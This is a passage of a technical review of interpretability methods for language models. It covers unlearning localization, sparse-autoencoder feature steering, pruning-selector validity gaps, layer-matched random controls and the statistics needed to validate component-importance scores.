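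The precision scores are weaker evidence about existing methods than they seem. MemFlex chooses whole modules, but the assigned weights were scattered at random, so every large module contained about the same share of them and no choice of modules could do much better than chance. Models trained normally may store facts in a more organized way, or spread them even more widely. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods. Applying that objective to a random set of weights of the same size would show how much of the oracle's advantage came from the location.

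### When the location moves

Fine-tuning can also change which components matter, so a score from the original model may be out of date before training ends. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compared unlearning biological knowledge with unlearning induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. The paper argues that localization seems to work for knowledge because the relevant circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks, which change little during training. On other tasks, the circuits change, so the original localization is a poor guide. Such changes might help explain why masks made no measurable difference in Seth and colleagues' fine-tuning study, although that study had other weaknesses.

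*Where Identity Lives* (2026) tries to remove a person's identity from models that process both images and text. It combines causal tracing with tests on the weights, because a layer that helps recall a fact may not be a good place to edit it. The MLP layers chosen this way were important for unlearning one identity without harming others, even when the method had no examples of what to retain.

Localization is easier when the test and the intervention are the same. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds attention heads that support a particular capability and removes the capability by ablating them. The score then has to predict only the effect of ablation, not whether new information can be successfully added at those heads.

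Some models may also be easier to change than others, whatever the score. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed. With each algorithm, unlearning the target did less damage to other knowledge in models that stored different kinds of knowledge more separately. A failed edit therefore doesn't prove that the score pointed to the wrong place.

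### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Steering raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the engineer has to choose among thousands of learned features. Many of these come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which compute a list of features a from an activation vector x and then rebuild x from that list:

a = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·a + b_dec

Each entry of a measures how active one feature is, and σ sets most entries to zero. Training keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to x while limiting how many features are active. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction.

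To steer with feature f, an engineer adds more of its direction v_f to the residual stream:

x_steered = x + α·m_f·v_f

Here m_f is a scale for the feature, such as its highest activation, and α sets the strength. With m_f = 8 and α = 2, she adds 16 times v_f. She usually chooses the feature by reading a description of the texts that activate it. This assumes that a feature active on text about cake will also make the model write about cake.

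Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having another language model describe each feature from 15 pieces of text, then use the description to predict which of 14 new pieces would activate the feature. Ten of the 14 were random, so always predicting "none" would be right about 71% of the time.

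For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give zero. A feature therefore can't score well just by making the model repeat a word such as "cake".

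Kendall's correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. If two of the SAEs were picked at random, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship weakened as more features were active at once:

| Features active per token (approximate) | Kendall correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
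| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.074 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The average correlation within rows is 0.165, with an interval that includes zero, so some of the overall correlation may arise because sparsity affects both scores. The comparison is also between SAEs, each averaged over 100 features, whereas an engineer normally has one SAE and needs to choose a feature from it. These correlations don't show whether the clearest features in an SAE are the best ones for steering.

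### Detecting a concept and producing it

A feature can respond to a concept without making the model express it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. To compute their scores, they first apply the logit lens, which converts a feature's direction directly into logits, as if it had reached the model's last layer. They take the 20 tokens with the highest logits as the feature's token list.

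The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that also appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and find the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

(1 − r/V)·p

and subtract the value without amplification. For a token near the top of a large vocabulary, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the rise in probability.

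One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, whose top-listed word was "primary", had an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it made the model write about a teacher and then repeat "school", as though continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Amplifying it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

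Few features scored high on both measures, and those that did were often awkward to steer with. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses", a word that often follows "contact". Input features were common in the first half of the model, and output features were common in the last third.

Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each steered text. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 with all features to 1.1–1.4 with only those scoring at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random had no significant effect. Using only the later layers raised the average to about 0.8, so layer choice accounts for part of the gain here too. The output score also helped within those layers.

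This test favours the output score because the test and the score both measure whether the feature promotes the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a steering benchmark, is more independent of the score because a language model rates the text, using the same three ratings as Wang, Hu and colleagues. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
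| SAE, all features, new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is true relative to AxBench's reported scores. Compared with their own run using all features, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the test, so an engineer who wants one of those concepts needs another feature or method. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked about twice as well as the best SAE result.

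### Descriptions of what a feature does

Descriptions usually cover only what activates a feature, so they can miss output features altogether. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found one that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. They introduced intervention scoring to test descriptions of a feature's effects:

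S = average of [log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | ordinary text)]

A second language model supplies the probabilities. If the description has a log probability of −17 after the steered text and −20 after the ordinary text, the difference is 3. A high average means that steering makes the description fit the text better.

A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature look easy to describe, because the model repeats the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same intervention strength, measured by the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering.

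They compared intervention scores with fuzzing scores, which test whether a description helps a language model recognize the tokens that activate a feature. In one late layer of Gemma-2-9B, the two scores were slightly negatively correlated, so features that were hard to describe by their inputs tended to be somewhat easier to describe by their effects. Of the five input-based scores, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of descriptions, so poor measurement of input descriptions doesn't explain why it is a weak guide to effects.

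### After choosing features that steer well

If many interpretable features can't steer, including them could obscure a stronger relationship between interpretability and steering among the features that can. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this by selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence. They amplified each feature tenfold on a neutral phrase, measured the change in the negative log probability of the most likely next token, and favoured features with a large change in either direction. Unlike the output score, this method needs no list of expected tokens.

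| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang, Hu and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. They also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably inflates the results for their method unless they measured the final scores on fresh prompts.

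The correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score from selection was −0.07, with an interval that included zero. They interpret this as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness, but the correlation does not use the final steering score. If selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, the first gains 200% and the second 100%, but the second still steers better. A near-zero correlation with gains therefore does not show that interpretability is unrelated to how well the selected features steer.

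Both selection methods test one feature at a time, so they can't show how features work together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) measured steering with increasing numbers of top-ranked features. With none of the ranking methods it tested did steering improve consistently as features were added. Eventually, features with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones, so an engineer steering with several features has to test the whole set together.

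## Testing a selector by removing what it ranks lowest and highest

An engineer who plans to prune a model can check a ranking of its components with a deletion test, which removes many components at once. She removes the lowest-ranked share and measures the damage, then restores the model and does the same with an equal share from the top. Repeating this for several shares gives two curves of damage against the share removed. If the ranking is good, the curve for the lowest-ranked components stays low and the curve for the highest-ranked components rises steeply.

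Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, call the distance between the curves the validity gap. For a selector S and a share k,

Gap(S, k) = damage from removing the highest k − damage from removing the lowest k

A random ranking should have a gap near zero, because its top and bottom are both random selections. A negative gap means the components at the bottom matter more than those at the top.

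In the earlier four-component network, the removal effects of A, B, C and D are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. The faulty score ranks them A, D, B, C from lowest to highest.

| Components removed | Loss from the lowest | Loss from the highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

Only the test with two components exposes the error, so an engineer should include the share she actually plans to remove.

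### Seven selectors on five models

Eswar and colleagues work at Lexsi Labs, which also developed CircuitKIT. They tested five base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They removed rows of weight matrices by setting them to zero. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, so removing the row fixes that number at zero. They ranked the rows of all attention and MLP blocks in a single list, which has about 1.4 million entries for Llama-3.1-8B, and did not retrain the models after removing rows.

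Four of the selectors are simple: random scores, the average size of a row's weights (magnitude), the average size of its output (mean activation), and a version of Wanda that adds up weight times input size along the row. The other three, which Eswar and colleagues call attribution methods, trace the model's output back to parts of the model. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over 16 steps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses fixed rules to pass shares of the output back through each layer. The consensus selector averages a row's LRP and integrated-gradients ranks.

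The table gives the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text after each removal. The intact model scores 10.6.

| Selector | Lowest 5% removed | Lowest 10% | Lowest 30% | Highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 40,100 | 762,000 | 645,000 |
| Magnitude | 91,800 | 2,190,000 | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda (by row) | 77,800 | 20,000 | 360,000 | 976,000 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 8,689 | 140,000 | 931,000 |
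| LRP | 71.3 | 219 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 18.3 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | 12.6 | 16.2 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |

A model that gave the same probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000. At 30% removal, all four simple selectors left models with a higher perplexity than that. The differences among these selectors therefore mean little, but the difference between any of them and the attribution methods is meaningful.

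Removing 30% of the rows badly damages even the best of these pruned models. The intact model's accuracy averaged 0.671 across eight standard tests, compared with 0.392 for the consensus model, 0.316 for random selection and 0.292 for LRP. LRP scored below random selection although its perplexity was about 900 times lower. That accuracy gap comes from BoolQ, where the random selections averaged 0.620 and LRP scored 0.378, probably because the models had collapsed toward opposite answers. Without BoolQ, LRP would be slightly ahead. With 10% of the rows removed, when an engineer might still use the model, integrated gradients and the consensus both scored about 0.58, while LRP fell to 0.325.

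The best selector also depended on the model and the share of rows removed. On Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 15% of rows that the consensus ranked lowest raised perplexity from 13.3 to 323, but removing 25% raised it to only 75. On Gemma-3-12B, removing 10% of rows with Wanda or mean activation did no measurable harm, leaving perplexity at 19.0 and average accuracy at 0.692, while integrated gradients raised perplexity to 57 at the same share. By 15%, the model pruned with Wanda had collapsed. Wanda and mean activation are therefore the better choices for removing 10% of Gemma's rows, although both ruined Llama-3.1-8B at that share.

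### A reproducible ranking can still be wrong

Researchers often check a score by recomputing it on different text and comparing the rankings. Eswar and colleagues measured this rank stability as the Spearman correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 text samples. The figures in the table are theirs, except for the last column, which is calculated from their perplexities. All the figures are for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows removed.

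| Selector | Rank stability | Perplexity without the lowest rows | Gap in perplexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda (by row) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 616,000 | 1.0 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 791,000 | 1.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |

Wanda's ranking hardly changed between samples, yet following it destroyed the model. Stability measures only whether a score gives the same ranking on different samples. Listing rows in the order they are stored in the model file would give a stability of 1 but no information about importance. Wanda's stability is close to 1 because the weights in its formula don't depend on the text, and the typical size of the inputs varies little between samples. Its ranking also had a correlation of −0.58 with that of integrated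 gradients, so the two tended to put rows in opposite orders.

This result is not evidence against ordinary Wanda, which removed half of the individual weights in Llama models with little damage when Wang, Guralnik and colleagues tested it. Adding the scores along a row favours rows with more inputs, and ranking all the model's rows together compares layers whose typical scores may differ.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that the most stable selector is the least faithful one. They compared five selectors from two families, and this result mostly reflects the difference between the families. Among the three attribution methods, the least stable, LRP, also pruned worst, and the same was true on Qwen3-8B. Low stability may therefore still be a useful warning, even though high stability does not show that a selector is faithful.

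Li and Subramani found a similar mismatch in circuits. They built a circuit for each example of a task and checked how many components recurred across the examples. For most tasks, removing the recurring components did much more damage than removing a random set with the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. On Boolean logic, however, removing them did little more damage than removing the random set, even though the circuits recurred from one example to the next.

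### Why the gap can favour the worse pruner

LRP has by far the largest validity gap in perplexity, almost six times that of integrated gradients. But after pruning the lowest-ranked rows, its model has a perplexity of 830, compared with 98 for integrated gradients. The gap subtracts this figure from the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked rows. That perplexity is in the millions, so subtracting 830 or 98 barely changes it. The gap favours LRP because it reflects almost only the damage from removing the highest-ranked rows, which an engineer never intends to delete.

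The perplexities in that half of the test are also far above 128,000, the level of guessing, where they measure only how confidently a ruined model predicts the wrong tokens. They change erratically with the share removed. Perplexity was 2.1 million after removing LRP's highest 25%, 8.3 million after removing 30%, and 1.4 million after removing 35%. Integrated gradients had the larger gap at 15% and 35%. Eswar and colleagues advise reading the most extreme values, where the calculation reaches its numerical limit, only as a sign that the model has collapsed. The same caution seems right for every value above the level of guessing.

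Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so taking logarithms turns the gap into a difference in loss. The gap becomes ln(8,320,000 / 830) = 9.2 for LRP and ln(1,400,000 / 97.8) = 9.6 for integrated gradients. Ranking the three attribution methods by this log gap then gives the same order as ranking them by how well they prune. The log gap is a better summary, but half of it still comes from rows that no one will remove. An engineer choosing a selector for pruning should compare the lower curves at her budget, and use the upper curves only to check that the ranking is informative.

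### Choosing layers and choosing rows

A selector that ranks every row in one list determines both how many rows to remove from each layer and which ones. A layer-matched control separates these effects by removing the same number of rows from each layer, but picking them at random. If the control does as well as the selector, only the number of rows the selector removed from each layer was useful, not which rows it picked within them.

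Eswar and colleagues ran this control for LRP and integrated gradients. The table shows perplexity after the removal of 30% of the rows.

| Rows removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LRP's lowest | 830 | 724 |
| Random, with LRP's number per layer | 459 | 649 |
| Integrated gradients' lowest | 97.8 | 229 |
| Random, with integrated gradients' number per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Random, from the whole model | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |

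On both models, removing the rows LRP picked did more damage than removing the same number of random rows from each layer. An engineer would have done better to use LRP only to decide how much to remove from each layer and then pick the rows at random. The difference on Qwen is small enough to be chance, but even on the most generous reading, LRP's choice of rows was no better than random.

Integrated gradients clearly passes the same test. Llama's perplexity was 762,286 with rows selected at random. It fell to 1,301 when the random selection took as many rows from each layer as integrated gradients does, and to 97.8 with the rows integrated gradients chose. Measured in loss, the number of rows per layer accounts for 71% of the improvement over random selection, and the choice of rows within each layer accounts for 29%.

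Layers matter so much because damage to an early layer affects everything after it. LRP and integrated gradients give their highest scores to early and middle layers, so they tend to remove rows from later ones. Magnitude and Wanda give higher scores to later layers, so they tend to remove rows from early ones. Eswar and colleagues count each weight matrix as a separate layer, so the controls probably also match the number of rows a selector takes from each kind of matrix.

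The reason deleting random rows does better than deleting the rows LRP selects is less obvious. Possibly, some rows in a layer are redundant with each other, and a random draw usually leaves some of them in place, while LRP's selection may delete them all.

Another control fits this explanation. Eswar and colleagues shuffled the ranks from integrated gradients before averaging them with LRP's, which adds noise to LRP's ranking, and then removed the 30% of rows with the lowest averages. Perplexity was 119, compared with 830 for LRP alone and 66.1 for the real consensus. With this much noise, nearly a quarter of the rows that LRP ranks at the very bottom are kept. Most of the consensus's advantage over LRP therefore requires no information from integrated gradients.

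Eswar and colleagues compare both layer-matched controls with the consensus and conclude that the choice of layers does not explain the consensus's success. The table instead compares each control with the selector it was matched to, and shows that the choice of layers is enough to explain LRP's success. Testing the same explanation for the consensus would require a control matched to the consensus's own layer counts.

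A control must also remove the same number of components. Eswar and colleagues compared selections of different sizes. Removing the 30% of rows that the consensus ranked lowest gave a perplexity of 66.1. Removing only the rows that were in LRP's lowest 30% but not in that of integrated gradients gave a better perplexity, 28.0, and they infer that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal. But two-thirds of the consensus's selection lies in the lowest 30% of both rankings, which implies that only about 10% of all rows are in LRP's lowest 30% alone. Removing 10% of rows by consensus gave a perplexity of 16.2, so the disputed rows were the worse choice.

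Removing only the rows that both methods ranked in their lowest 30%, about 20% of the total, gave a perplexity of 10.7, almost the same as the intact model's. This is hard to reconcile with the curve for the consensus ranking. Removing only the lowest 5% of that ranking gave 12.6, even though those rows should all be among the ones removed in the first test.

### Installing a behaviour

A ranking that is useful for pruning may not identify the components behind a specific behaviour. Eswar and colleagues tested this by using the scores to make instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests more often. They compared each harmful request with a similar harmless one, looked for rows that pushed the model toward complying mainly when the request was harmful, and set those rows to zero. The score also penalized rows that the model needs for ordinary text.

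On Llama-3.1-8B, the attribution methods raised the refusal rate for two categories of harmful request to between 82% and 95%, while the models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Integrated gradients and LRP both succeeded, although their top 1% of rows had a Jaccard overlap of only 3% to 6%. This suggests many different sets of rows can produce the same change.

Layer-matched controls for LRP failed in all five categories. In one category, LRP's rows gave a refusal rate of 0.926, while three random selections averaged 0.264. So LRP selected useful rows in this test, though it had not in the pruning test. One difference is that this test compares two similar requests, which cancels out rows that matter for both, while the ranking for general pruning involves no such comparison.

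Comparing the edited model with the controls makes the effect look larger than it is, because removing random rows can reduce refusals. In one category, the unedited model refused 48.8% of harmful requests, the control 27.4% and the edited model 81.4%. The edit gained 54 points over the control but only about 33 over the original model. Eswar and colleagues also chose the best of 36 settings for LRP and tested the controls only at that setting. This choice is unlikely to explain gaps of 45 points or more, but a fairer comparison would also choose the best of those settings for the random selections.

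The edit also raised the refusal rate on a harder set of harmless requests that look harmful, from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88. In two categories, the edit had to remove about 10% of the rows, and the model could no longer solve arithmetic word problems.

### Earlier tests with random pruning

In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested whether engineers need importance scores to prune attention heads. They removed random heads from translation models and BERT, then fine-tuned the pruned models. A translation model lost less than 1 BLEU point with 75% of its heads removed, and BERT lost less than 1 point of accuracy on average with half of its heads removed.

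They also tested earlier findings about which layers contain the most important heads. For each budget, they compared a model that kept more heads in those layers with one that kept fewer. The table gives BLEU scores for English-to-Russian translation, where the intact model scored 29.09.

| Heads removed | More kept in important layers | Fewer kept in important layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
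| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Neither choice was consistently better, and the differences were not much larger than the variation between random draws, which had a standard deviation of about 0.2. The location of the heads mattered somewhat in BERT, where removing the middle layers did more damage than removing the same number from the top and bottom in 14 of 16 comparisons.

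Budhraja and colleagues conclude that interpreting attention heads does not strongly inform pruning, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They varied the number of heads per layer and picked the heads within each layer at random, so they tested the choice of layers but not of individual heads. They also trained the translation models for 30 more epochs after pruning, which gave the remaining heads time to compensate for the removed ones. Michel and colleagues did not retrain, and their translation model deteriorated sharply after losing more than 20% of its heads, even though they used a score to choose which heads to remove.

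*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports that subnetworks chosen by importance did considerably better than others of similar size. In many cases, however, even the "bad" subnetworks performed well once researchers reset their weights to the pre-trained values and fine-tuned them separately. A deletion test without retraining would have exaggerated how much the choice of subnetwork mattered for those models.

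In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used a layer-matched control on individual weights. They studied methods that prune an image classifier before training, when its weights are still random. One of these methods, SNIP, scores each weight by the size of weight times gradient, the usual first-order estimate. Frankle and colleagues let each method choose which weights to prune, then shuffled the pruned positions within each layer and trained the network as usual.

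Shuffling left accuracy unchanged or improved it for all four methods. The methods had found useful proportions of weights to keep in each layer, but their choice of individual weights added nothing. This is easiest to understand for magnitude pruning, because a layer's weights before training are random draws from one distribution. No position has a special role, and only the spread of the distribution differs between layers. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) found that shuffling hardly changed the distribution of the remaining weights.

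Shuffling the positions of the pruned weights did reduce accuracy when Frankle and colleagues pruned trained networks by magnitude, and when they applied SNIP after some training. The same formula can therefore be useful only for deciding how much to prune from each layer in one setting, but also for picking individual weights in another, so an engineer has to run the control on the model she intends to prune.

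### When random heads do as well

In recent work, some selectors still perform only as well as random controls. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) deals with attacks in which misleading text in an image makes a model name the text instead of the object. The method finds attention heads responsible for this error and switches them off. In a test on a large vision-language model, the paper compared these heads with randomly selected ones, using the same number in each layer.

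On the easy and medium sets of 3,166 questions, the two selections differed by at most five correct answers. On the hard set, the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. The paper therefore doesn't claim that its selection is better for this kind of model. Even the advantage on the hard set is uncertain, because there was only one random draw per set.

A selector that ties with a control of random heads from the same layers may have chosen the right layers, or the task may be so easy that almost any choice works. Comparing the control with random heads from the whole model would help distinguish these explanations. If both do equally well, the choice of layers made no difference either.

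The layer-matched control can also be too weak or too harsh. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) removed five heads that a score had picked, mostly from the first layer of an OLMo model, and accuracy on one task fell by 80.5 percentage points. Removing five random heads with the same layer distribution lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Because removing almost any five heads from that layer does serious damage, even a good score can't beat this control by much. In a Pythia model, the random selections changed accuracy by anywhere from −73 points to +1, so a comparison with just one of them could have either supported the score or counted against it.

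Some controls match more than the layer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests removing 1,000 individual weights. For each one, the control removes a random weight from the same matrix and size decile, which rules out that the targeted weights matter only because they are large. Looser matching can raise the control's score. In *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of audio models, two random selections that matched only the range of layers scored higher than eight of the ten that matched the number of heads in every layer.

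Rank correlations need a similar control. Suppose two heads in an early layer have removal effects of 1.1 and 1.0, and two in a late layer have effects of 0.2 and 0.1. A score that ranks the early layer first but reverses the order within each layer still has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the true effects. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating correlations within layers. Its scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the effects of ablation in Pythia models, so the scores contain information about components as well as layers.

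This check matters most when importance differs greatly between layers. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads by masking them one at a time and measuring the rise in loss. In a Llama 3 model, the heads with the largest effects were mostly in layers 11 to 14 and at the two ends of the network, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 had effects near zero. A selector could therefore avoid much of the damage from removing heads by using only these layer numbers.

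The number of random draws limits how strong the evidence can be. If b of R random selections do at least as well as the selector, a simple p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is 0.5 with one control draw and 0.25 with three, the number Eswar and colleagues used in the refusal test. They rely instead on the size of the differences. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) uses 20 draws for most of its comparisons, for which the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, and 250 draws for two of them, which lowers the minimum to 0.004. One of its sets of heads beat all 20 controls matched for both layer and attention to the image, but did not beat all 20 matched for layer alone.

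## How much data a validation needs

Adding random draws strengthens a comparison between a selector and its controls, but it doesn't strengthen a correlation across selectors, which needs more selectors. An engineer validating a score therefore has to decide what she wants to know, because that determines what counts as one observation.

| Question | One observation | What adds evidence |
|---|---|---|
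| Does the score predict the effects of removing single components? | A component | More measured removal effects, on more text |
| Is this selection good enough to act on? | A modified model | More test questions, and more selections if the engineer will reuse the method |
| Do selectors with better scores, such as higher faithfulness, give better outcomes? | A selector | More selectors |

### Components and modified models

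A single model usually has enough components for a correlation between scores and removal effects. If rho is 0.5 across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.62, treating the heads as independent. Noise in the measurements is a bigger problem, because it pulls the correlation toward zero:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of effects)

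Reliability is the share of the variation between components that is not measurement noise. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities of the scores and the removal effects are 0.8 and 0.5, the engineer will observe a correlation of about 0.57. She might then reject a good score because she measured the removal effects on too little text. She should also compute the scores and the effects on separate text, since shared errors would raise the correlation.

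To judge a pruned model, she can give it and the intact model the same questions. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then approximately

√(d / n)

where n is the number of questions and d is the share that exactly one of the models gets right. With d = 0.12 and 1,000 questions, it is 1.1 percentage points. If each model had its own 1,000 questions and an accuracy of about 0.755, it would be 1.9 points.

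These questions measure one pruned model, which is enough if she plans to release only that model. To learn whether the selector would perform equally well again, she has to compute the scores on new text, prune the model again and test the result.

### Selectors

With n selectors, a Spearman correlation is significant at the two-sided 5% level if its size exceeds roughly

tanh(1.96 × 1.03 / √(n − 3))

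where tanh reverses the transformation from rho to z that gave the earlier confidence intervals. For n = 10 this gives 0.64, and exact tables give 0.65. The number of selectors needed to detect a true correlation rho is about

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.03 / z)²

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of a significant result if the correlation is real. For rho = 0.5, z is 0.549 and n is 30.6, so the test needs about 30 selectors.

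| True correlation | Selectors needed for 80% power | Power with 10 selectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 31 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 15 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 81% |

With ten selectors, a researcher would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about 70% of the time. When she did detect it, her estimate would be too high, because only correlations above 0.65 would be significant. The −0.78 that Seth and colleagues found for pruning may be exaggerated for the same reason.

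Thirty distinct selectors are hard to find, since even CircuitKIT has only fourteen scoring methods. Running ten selectors with five seeds each gives 50 points on a graph but still only ten selectors, and using more test questions per model would not add any. Testing more models and tasks shows whether the correlation is stable. In Seth and colleagues' audit it changed sign between tasks, so an average over a few tasks would be a poor predictor of the correlation on the next one. An engineer with one model to prune does not need to know whether the correlation holds across models and tasks, and probably can't find out.

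### How much rankings vary

The exact effect of a component differs between prompts, and fast approximations add more variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* patched every connection in GPT-2 small on the names task. The standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. For EAP scores, which are fast approximations of that effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

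Let c be the standard deviation divided by the mean. If two connections have independent errors and their true scores differ by 10%, separating the scores by two standard errors takes about 800c² prompts. That is 200 prompts when c = 0.5 and 800 when c = 1. Scores close to a pruning cutoff may differ by only 1%, which requires 100 times as many prompts.

The same paper reports circuit searches on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the original prompts. Across three tasks and three models, pairs of circuits from different samples had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes fell into separate clusters, which suggests that the search was finding a few distinct circuits. Redundant components could cause this.

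Very different circuits sometimes worked about equally well. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the years task, with only three connections in common. The circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar pattern when it repeated each search three times. It also tested whether circuits worked better on the kind of input they came from, and found no reliable evidence that they did. Depending on the model, this test had 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026. More papers should report the smallest effect their tests could reliably detect, because without it readers can't tell whether a null result rules out a large effect.

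Overlap also depends on whether the engineer compares the components she keeps or the ones she removes. The components kept in Seth and colleagues' Gemma circuits had an average overlap of 0.81. The 30% left out of two such circuits would have an overlap of only about 0.61, compared with 0.18 by chance. An engineer who prunes should report the overlap of the components she removes, and then compare the pruned models.

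Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of the instability to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG gives every step between the corrupt and clean prompts equal weight, even if an activation changes much more in some steps than in others. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first step and 0.1 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 5. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, giving 1.0 × 3 = 3, while CEAP gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. When Wu and colleagues searched for circuits in four separate sets of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

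Better scoring did not remove the differences between sentence templates. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement, the templates formed two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common. A large set of prompts from a few templates therefore contains much less information than its size suggests. The effective number of prompts is

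n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

where m is the number of prompts per template. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation that comes from stable differences between templates. With 1,000 prompts from four templates and an ICC of 0.5, n_eff is only 8. Generating another 1,000 prompts from the same templates would barely increase it.

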